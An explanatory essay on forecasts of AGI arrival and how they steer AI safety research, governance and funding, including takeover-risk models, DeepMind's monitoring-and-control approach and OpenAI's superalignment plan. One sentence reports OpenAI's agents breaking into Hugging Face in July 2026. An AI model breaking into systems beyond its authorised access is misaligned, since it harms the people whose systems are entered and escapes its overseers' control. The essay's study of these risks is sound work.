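# How forecasts of AGI arrival shape AI safety research, governance and funding

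## What forecasts of AGI arrival say and how far they disagree

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for its arrival, and forecasters define it differently. Researchers, governments and donors plan around these forecasts, which affect which safety problems seem worth studying first, how soon laws have to take effect, and how quickly foundations ought to spend their money. As of late 2026, published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of that spread comes from forecasters using similar names for different events, and the rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

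Superintelligence is a level of capability beyond AGI. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines it as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it could last months or decades. Arguments for a fast takeoff usually rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up further research.

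Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides that loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort yields better AI. If any link is weak, the whole loop slows. Some economists doubt the link from labour to effort, since AI research also needs computing power, and extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve little if they have to share the same chips. So someone can expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two and still expect a slow takeoff. In November 2026, Davidson's own views shifted strongly towards earlier automation of research, but only moderately towards the idea that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

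### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline, in this debate, is a probability distribution over the year in which some stated milestone arrives. People usually quote one number from it, and the choice of number can shift the apparent forecast by years. Suppose an imaginary forecaster writes down these chances for AGI:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
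| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 8% | 18% |
| 2030 | 9% | 27% |
| 2031 | 7% | 34% |
| 2032 | 5% | 39% |
| 2033 | 4% | 43% |
| 2034 | 3% | 46% |
| 2035 | 3% | 49% |
| 2036 | 2% | 51% |
| 2037 to 2060 | 1% a year | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% in all | |

The forecaster considers 2030 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but gives it only a 9% chance. The chance of arrival reaches 10% at the end of 2028 and 50% in 2036. This median is later than the most likely year because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. A journalist could report the same forecast as "AGI most likely in 2030" or "AGI expected by 2036" without misquoting it.

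The median also depends on any conditions attached to the forecast. Suppose the forecaster reports a median only for the cases in which AGI arrives by 2060, which together have a probability of 75%. The median is then the year in which the cumulative probability of arrival passes half of 75%, or 37.5%. That year is 2032, four years earlier than the median without the condition, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

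*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows that a forecaster's modal year can differ from their median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" (a very fast form of recursive self-improvement) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The team kept the scenario centred on 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and because 2027 was still his modal year, the single year he thought most likely.

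Labels such as "short" and "long" timelines are even less precise. They are relative and mean little without a specified milestone and range of years.

### How much the milestone matters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in the autumn of 2023 of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together,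 at 2027 and 2037.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be close to doing every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are 69 years apart, but they offer some guesses. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations, or forecast adoption despite the instructions. The questions also differed. The one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, while the one about occupations followed a series of specific examples (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), which may have changed people's expectations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey from the same series, where the forecast for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 122 years away, also more than sixty years later than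 for all tasks.

Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. For the all-tasks milestone, respondents asked to name the year that matched a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The published estimate of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. Because the format changes the answer this much, neither the exact year nor a ten-year gap between two surveys with different wording supports a firm conclusion.

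Other surveys have used different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about machines that collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is easier to reach than the AI Impacts milestone because the machines don't have to do every task and only have to beat the median worker.

### The spread in late 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project on 10 November, gives some of the earliest dates. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term roughly means that an AI company would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before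 2028. They relied most on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.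 Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date therefore depends on a condition, as in the invented example. Combined, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance without the condition reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. A footnote to the same post also words the milestone differently, as AI that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of performance over a vaguer range of work.

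The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones, but most of the gap remains when the milestones are more alike. An automated AI researcher need not be able to run a law practice, so a person could hold both dates without contradiction. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of them. Yet its forecasters give this harder milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's experts give the easier one about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's requirements on price and on majority agreement might explain a few years of the gap, as might the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody slows development, but they are unlikely to explain decades.

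Timing explains some of the remaining difference, since the panel answered six months before METR's assessment appeared. But in August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, already gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so these forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress.

### Disagreement about pace

Forecasts of the pace of AI progress are easiest to compare when everyone forecasts the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task, timed by how long it takes a human expert, an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, experts and superforecasters expected a horizon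 of about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, that result made the panel's short-range forecasts look too slow.

Whether 2050 is also too late depends on how well progress in software predicts progress in other work. Many coding problems are easier to train on because a program can check the answers automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and the tests now include work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse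 than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who expects skill at checkable tasks to carry over to judgement soon has reason to favour the AI Futures Project's dates, while someone who expects this to happen slowly has reason to stay nearer the panel's.

Forecasters also have not settled what happens once AI does the research. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of the all-tasks milestone, and 60% within thirty years. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about the effects of automated AI research to find out where they disagreed most.

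*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's October 2026 survey report, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and they don't give a median date. According to a Korean-language summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults from an online opt-in panel and 1,334 staff answered in August, and the question concerned only what would be technically possible. The two groups held similar views of what AI could already do, so the 52-point gap mostly reflects different expectations of how fast it will improve. In a repeat survey in September, the adults' figure was 44%.

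In the same survey, over half of the staff but only 5% of US workers thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work. This comparison is weaker because the milestone depends on the respondent's job, and a programmer and a nurse have different work in mind.

Forecasters are also unsure of their own dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed with one another, a wide range of possible dates would remain.

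### The people in the debate

Accelerationists argue that AI development should go faster, or that no special rules should slow it. Safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI under human control, and some of them, along with outside campaigners, want a pause or a deliberate limit on speed. AI companies employ people with differing views, and policymakers have to write rules before anyone knows who is right. Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, doubt that the debate should be about an arrival date. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides. Timelines do not sort them neatly, since each group contains people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late or not at all. A Carnegie Endowment study of the narrower debate about jobs shows that dates and attitudes are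 only loosely related. Its "alarmed" camp, which includes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expects AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly a decade, while its "patient" camp, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, expects gradual change over several decades. The "excited" camp, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen, believes AI will create more opportunities for workers than it removes, but has no date attached to it. AI researchers also disagree about speed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% preferred the current pace.

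## How an expected date changes a plan

A forecast date does not by itself tell anyone what to do. A planner also has to estimate how much their work would help if AGI arrived on that date, and how much that help would be worth. For work that tries to prevent a catastrophe, the reasoning fits on one line:

*expected impact = probability of an arrival date × reduction in risk if AGI arrives then × value of what that reduction saves*

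The planner repeats this for each possible date and adds up the results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the last two terms combined "leverage". Because the terms multiply, someone can be right to put most of their effort into a fairly unlikely date if their work would do far more good in that case, and little into a likely one if nobody could change the outcome.

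### Lead time

A project's lead time is how long it takes to have an effect. Safety work that pays off after AGI arrives usually has little value, because people will already have made the decisions it could have improved. The simplest way to account for this is to multiply a project's value by the chance that AGI has not arrived by the time the project pays off.

In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much the possible arrival of transformative AI reduces the value of writing a book. He allows about five years to plan, write and publish the book and for it to influence its readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the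 rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because most plans need to have paid off by then.

Forecasts of earlier arrival imply a bigger cut. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. On those figures, a project keeps 72% of its value if it pays off in January 2029, 37% if it pays off in January 2033 and 24% if it pays off in January 2037. To match a project that pays off at once, these projects would have to be about 1.4, 2.7 and 4.2 times as valuable.

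This arithmetic undervalues projects whose benefits arrive gradually. A new research group might publish something useful in its first year and much more in its fifth, so if AGI arrived in year three, the group would lose only the later work. There is also a 50% chance that AGI arrives after the median date, so work due after that date could still be useful.

AGI may not be the right deadline either. In *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post for Multiplier, Trevor Levin argues for measuring the time until people make the most important decisions about AI. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Levin he would place roughly 15% of that "decision importance" before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. By this measure, someone who finishes a master's degree at the end of 2028 misses only the first 15%. Greenblatt's dates for decision importance are noticeably later than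 the capability dates in the same post, so the choice of deadline can change a plan even if the forecasts stay the same.

### Which date to aim for

Forethought's note compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, to see where leverage is greatest. It leaves aside how likely each date is.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies very likely reaches AGI first, in a world much like the present one. There are no binding international agreements, capabilities then rise quickly, and safety organisations have more money than they can spend well in the time left. In the 2035 scenario, AI at today's level or above has had about a decade to spread through the economy, and there is a substantial chance that China leads. In the 2045 scenario, the US and China are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower if it starts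 later.

The value of some strategies depends on when AGI arrives. Outreach to high-school students and support for junior politicians who might rise later are much less useful if AI automates its own research in 2027. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most useful in that case.

Forethought also separates two ways to improve the long-term future. The first is to make an AI takeover less likely, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second is to improve a future without a takeover, for example by preventing a coup that relies on AI, and its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Each is therefore worth more if the other succeeds, since preventing a takeover achieves much less if a few people then seize permanent power.

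To compare dates for work against takeover, Mia and Will each estimated in the note the value of a future without AI takeover. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching something close to the best possible future, and that any of four failures would make this very unlikely. Each probability in the table is conditional on humanity having avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above.

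| | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people have good enough starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
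| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Will's totals are much lower than Mia's, mostly because he is more pessimistic about people's values. This difference doesn't affect the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratios within each author's estimates.

Suppose someone could reduce takeover risk by *r*₂₇ in the 2027 scenario and by *r*₃₅ in the 2035 scenario. On Mia's numbers, they have more leverage in 2027 if

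*r*₂₇ × 0.21 > *r*₃₅ × 0.27, or *r*₂₇ / *r*₃₅ > 0.27 / 0.21 ≈ 1.29.

By Mia's numbers, work aimed at 2027 must cut risk by at least 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to be the better choice. By Will's, it must cut risk by at least 54% more (0.068 / 0.044 ≈ 1.54). If a researcher could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035, they would need to cut it by at least 1.29 points (Mia) or 1.54 points (Will) in 2027. By the same method, work aimed at 2045 must cut risk by at least 93% (Mia) or 58% (Will) more than work aimed at 2035. Mia's 93% looks too high, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. Using 0.157 would lower the threshold to about 75%.

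The 2035 scenario comes out best partly because it has the lowest total risk of a power grab. If the US dominates, Mia puts the risk of a coup there at 22% in the 2027 scenario, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, since a slower takeoff gives institutions more time to prepare. But she also thinks China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 30% to 50% across the three scenarios, and that extreme concentration of power would follow in about half of those cases.

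The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumption about near-best futures. A reader who cares only about the first two rows, avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, would get a threshold of 4% from Mia's figures and 6% from Will's. Most of the 29% and 54% thresholds comes from the two rows about values and reflection, where Mia calls her numbers "illegible guesses".

A slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have given the short timeline the highest value, according to the paper. Its authors first expected longer timelines to look best, but became much less sure because they expected China to have more influence if AGI arrived later. They put more weight on the conceptual point that planners should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

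Their advice depends on whom it is for. They think people who already know the field and can immediately start work on preventing an AI takeover should probably focus on the earliest dates. They suggest that funders focus on dates nearer 2035, because money is hard to spend well quickly. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, they tentatively suggest dates such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover by default if AGI comes late.

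### Adding the probabilities

An invented example shows what happens when the probabilities go back in. A researcher must choose between building a monitoring tool for current AI systems, which would take six months, and setting up a training programme for new researchers, which would take four years. She estimates how many percentage points each would take off the risk of takeover:

| Project | 2027 scenario | 2035 scenario | 2045 scenario |
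|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Training programme | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

She gives the three scenarios probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, and uses Mia's published values for the future. The tool scores (0.25 × 2 × 0.21) + (0.45 × 0.5 × 0.27) + (0.30 × 0.1 × 0.14), which is about 0.17. The training programme scores zero in the 2027 scenario but about 0.25 overall, so she should choose it.

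Then she sees new evidence and raises the probability of the 2027 scenario to 50%, which lowers the others proportionally, to 30% and 20%. The tool now scores about 0.25 and the programme about 0.16, so she should switch to the tool. The two projects tie when the probability of the 2027 scenario is about 36%.

Mia's other guesses matter as much as the date. With Will's values instead of hers, the two projects tie at 42%. If the tool would cut risk by only one point in 2027 instead of two, they tie at 53%, and the new evidence should not change her mind. Two people with the same forecast can therefore reasonably choose different projects, and they could find out why by comparing their estimates of what each project would achieve.

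### The case for acting on short timelines

Many safety researchers think they can achieve more if AGI comes soon. One reason, according to Delaney in *What timelines to act on*, is that few people take an early intelligence explosion seriously, so those who do have unusual influence. If AGI comes later, governments and large donors will have had years to get involved, and one more person will matter less. Safety researchers also have close ties to the companies now in the lead, and they could lose that access if a government project or Chinese companies took the lead.

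Delaney also argues that the near future is easier to predict. AI that automates research in 2027 will probably resemble current models, so researchers can test their methods on similar systems now. Researchers preparing for 2045 have to guess what the technology, companies and politics will be like. Multiplier similarly distinguishes a master's degree, which stays useful under many conditions, from research designed for distant dates, which could address the wrong kind of system.

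The risk of AI takeover is probably higher if AGI arrives early. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well if capabilities jump quickly. Forethought gives one serious reason for doubt. Current models learn from human text and absorb much about human values, which may make them unusually easy to align, and early superintelligence is especially likely to come from this kind of model. Forethought still judges the total risk to be lower on longer timelines. But a high risk is a reason to plan around early dates only for people who can reduce it in the time available, and someone with no relevant skills or contacts can do little about it.

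Extra time could give the field more resources and knowledge. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after another eight years. Researchers would also know more. Only in the last few years have they analysed some important threats in depth, including coups that rely on AI and the gradual loss of human influence.

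Delaney also argues that it is easier to start with work for short timelines and switch to work for longer ones than to do the reverse. That holds for tasks that people can postpone without loss. The argument is weaker for anything that compounds, such as a research field or a movement, because a founder who waits five years cannot make up the lost growth later.

### Planning for three years, then for one

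Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for short timelines, has drawn specific advice from this reasoning and has publicly changed his dates. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, posted on 22 December 2024, he gave a median estimate of three years until AGI, by which he meant AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He advised readers to skip intermediate steps. For example, someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to qualify for a job at an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company now. He also advised researchers outside AGI companies to multiply the importance of their research by the chance that an AGI company would use it. He agreed that some bets on long timelines made sense, but thought people should discount them.

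In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and the progress that occurred had affected the world less than he expected. On 17 November he added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* saying he had returned his median to around the end of 2027, where it had started less than two years earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment of research at Anthropic.

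In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gives more urgent advice than he did before. His median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence is perhaps early 2028, and he expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) during an intelligence explosion, in a substantial share of cases only pausing AI development or aggressively limiting its speed within 6–12 months would avert catastrophe. He thinks most people in non-technical safety work have projects that are unlikely to produce results that soon.

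He wants them to switch to one of three campaigns. They could press the AI companies to slow down without government involvement, or lobby California for a law or executive order. They could also lobby the federal government if an incident occurs that is about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He recommends that outside technical researchers measure AI progress and how companies use their computing power, which would help make a pause workable, and investigate signs of danger inside the companies. He would keep some people on alignment and control in case superintelligence does come soon.

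Besides an early date, Jurkovic's advice requires leverage to be much greater in the next year than afterwards, and a campaign to have a reasonable chance of succeeding in that time. With a median of early 2028, superintelligence has about an even chance of arriving later, so a project that produces results in early 2028 would keep about half its value. If leverage were the same on every date, a slow project more than twice as good as a quick campaign would still be the better choice. However, a successful slowdown would delay superintelligence and give slower projects time to finish, which favours his proposal.

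His forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. This is the right assumption for deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown, since it describes what happens without one, but someone choosing a five-year project should allow for the chance that other people's campaigns succeed. In comments under the 2024 post, when his median for AGI was the end of 2027, Jurkovic put his median for superintelligence about a year and a half later, in mid-2029, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war.

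The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people were right to move their dates earlier after METR's assessment, but should have made much of that change months before. He also worries that some of them are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) sets two conditions that few single projects could meet: a plan must not need more time than 2027 might allow, and it must either still work if the crucial events come later or have a fallback.

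### Spreading projects across dates

Ord recommends preparing collectively for both early and late arrival. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to early arrival, but would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

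Organisations, research fields and senior careers in government take years to build and can keep growing for decades. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. If he had considered only the first three years, he would probably have found a better use of his time.

He also thinks a later date changes which projects make sense. If transformative AI is two years away, he sees no point in trying to build a European alternative to the American companies, but if it is ten years away, this could be the most important project of all. By 2035 the leading companies and the technology may be different, and the public may be far more concerned, so he advises people to be wary of giving up their principles to please whoever is in charge now.

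Individuals need not hedge in all these directions. Ord suggests that each person specialise, while governments and the safety community make sure somebody is working on each plausible period. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar point in a May interview with Qureshi. He said that new graduates and senior government officials shouldn't all plan for the shortest timeline, because an official can act this year, while a graduate may have much more influence in ten years.

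Ord's case depends on how often slow projects are many times better than immediate ones. A slow project with an 80% chance of finishing in time needs to be only 1.25 times as good as an immediate one. At 20% it needs to be five times as good, and at 10%, ten times. Ord's median leaves plenty of time for slow projects, but Jurkovic's leaves much less. Ord also gave his interview four months before METR's assessment. He accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and says that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. In his essay for Forethought, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. That guess doesn't support a general rule in favour of slow projects, but it does count against telling everyone to drop them.

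### Whether a good plan should depend on forecasts

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022) that better timeline forecasts would be less useful than many people in effective altruism assumed. He thought many good policies were worth pursuing on almost any timeline. He did not want all timeline research to stop, and still valued it far above a random research topic. He later changed his mind because he came to believe that most policymakers act only when a problem seems urgent, and that someone has to give them a credible reason to think it is.

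Some campaigners for a pause favour a stronger version, that a good intervention should not depend on forecast updates. If people change projects with every new model, they lose months each time and may end up with a faster but worse project. Jurkovic's changes to his median make this a reasonable worry. Someone who abandoned a two-year project in December 2024 because of his forecast could otherwise be finishing it now.

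Forecasters with very different dates sometimes reach the same conclusions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gives about 20%. They share two conclusions that don't depend on which probability is right. Both think that society needs a workable plan in either case, and that the US should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

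Choices between projects with different lead times are more sensitive to the expected date. In the invented example, the researcher could raise her probability for 2027 from 10% to 30% and still choose the training programme, because both figures are below 36%, the point at which her two options are equally good. A rise from 30% to 45% should change her choice. A forecast update is worth acting on when it crosses such a threshold by enough to justify switching, which most updates will not do.

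Choosing a project that works equally well on any date would avoid the problem, but it would reduce risk less. Suppose the researcher had a third option that cut the risk by 0.7 points in all three scenarios. It would score about 0.15 whether she gave 2027 a 25% or a 50% chance, so the forecast would hardly affect its score. But it would score below both the monitoring tool and the training programme with either forecast.

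## How expected dates steer technical safety research

Technical safety projects take very different amounts of time to produce results. A researcher can retrain a small model to tell users what they want to hear less often, and measure the improvement the same day. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decisions in any intelligent agent, may take decades to produce a usable method, or may never produce one.

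An expected date affects the choice between such projects because it limits the time available and, as Delaney argued, changes how closely AGI is likely to resemble the models researchers can study now. If AGI comes late and works on different principles, a theorem about agents in general is more likely to apply to it than a training method designed for language models.

### DeepMind's anytime approach

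In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how expected arrival dates shape their research agenda. They assume that nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive. Their milestone is "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. By "short timelines" they mean that such a system arrives before the end of this decade, which was more than four years away when they wrote in April 2025.

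Safety researchers support their assumptions about when AGI will arrive with forecasts that disagree widely. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power needed to train AI with estimates for the human brain, and reached a median of 2052 for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. Two years later she moved the median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. Davidson's 2023 model gave 2043. Forecasters also have a poor record. In a database of 95 predictions from before 2015, the experts' predictions contradicted one another and could not be distinguished from those of amateurs.

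None of those medians falls before 2030, so the case for taking short timelines seriously depends on the early tail of the forecasts. The most bullish figure Shah and colleagues cite is an 80% chance, from the forecasting site Metaculus, that AI will pass a long version of the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges conduct two-hour interviews and try to tell a machine from people. A system could pass it while falling well short of Exceptional AGI. Still, a 15% chance of something this dangerous justifies preparing for it.

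Shah and colleagues argue that exceptional AGI might arrive before 2030, and that research that takes many years would not be ready. A company building such systems therefore needs safety measures that it can put in place whenever they become necessary, which they call an "anytime" approach. They concentrate on methods that fit the way companies already train models. For example, two copies of a model can show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers, and the judge's verdict then guides further training. If training fails to produce a model with the right goals, monitoring the model and limiting its access should contain the harm. They leave out foundational research that could take many years, even though they think it could make AI safer in the end.

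This conclusion assumes both that the date is uncertain and that developers will keep building AI much as they do now, by scaling up computing power, data and learning algorithms. When Shah and colleagues looked for evidence of the second assumption, they looked only about five years ahead. If progress within the current paradigm stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, but much of the danger will also go away. If a different paradigm replaces the current one, the danger will remain and many of their plans will no longer be appropriate.

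They further assume that AI won't improve in large, sudden jumps unless its inputs, such as computing power and research effort, also jump. This lets them try each method on slightly weaker systems first and put off the special problems of superintelligence. But progress could still be fast in calendar time. If AI starts to automate its own research, the next level of capability could be only a small technical step away and still arrive before anyone has tested the safety measures for it. They therefore propose using AI to speed up safety research as well.

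### Anytime work or a mixture

An uncertain date gives a company good reason to have anytime measures ready, but it is a much weaker reason for the whole field to work on nothing else. Shah and colleagues defend anytime work as the main approach for a company at the frontier, and they also recommend investing in slower research, including agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system behaves.

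A simple model shows when a mixture is best. Suppose a field can assign *a* researchers to anytime work and *m* to slow theoretical work. In both, four times as many researchers achieve twice as much, because the first ones take the most promising problems. Anytime work is useful whenever AGI arrives. Theory pays off with probability *p*, the chance that it is ready in time and applies to the systems people actually build, and is then worth *k* times as much as the same effort on anytime work. The field wants to maximise

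√*a* + *pk*√*m*.

The best split puts *m*/*a* = (*pk*)², which gives these shares for theory:

| Chance that theory pays off | Worth the same if it does | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39% | 72% | 91% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 4% | 14% | 39% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from diminishing returns. A nearer date lowers *p* and reduces theory's share, but not to zero. To justify doing only anytime work, someone has to believe that theory has practically no chance, or that the thousandth researcher on anytime work achieves about as much as the first. The model also overstates the value of anytime work by assuming that it stays fully useful if the date is late, even though a new paradigm could make it obsolete by then.

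Nobody knows *p* or *k*, which weakens the case for theory in this calculation. Shah and colleagues warn that work on future problems may produce infeasible or unnecessary measures, since researchers have little evidence about systems that don't exist. Someone who puts *p* at 2% for that reason can reasonably leave theory to a handful of people.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that existing training methods would not control it, because they rely on people to judge what a model does. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which was promised 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.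 The team planned to build an AI safety researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a vast scale, and have it work out how to align superintelligence.

Leike explained the mid-2027 date in a podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He wanted a goal the team could achieve and that would still be useful if AI improved very fast. Working back from that date, he hoped to have nearly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, and to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make it trustworthy. That left about two years for the open research questions, after which most of the work would be engineering.

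His deadline could move with the technology. The team had already tried to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for safety research and found it not very useful. If models improved slowly, the automated researcher would arrive late, but so would superintelligence, while faster progress would force the team to change the plan. This flexibility is attractive when the date is uncertain, because the automated researcher becomes available about when people need it. The plan works only if AI becomes good enough to do safety research some time before it becomes too dangerous to trust with it.

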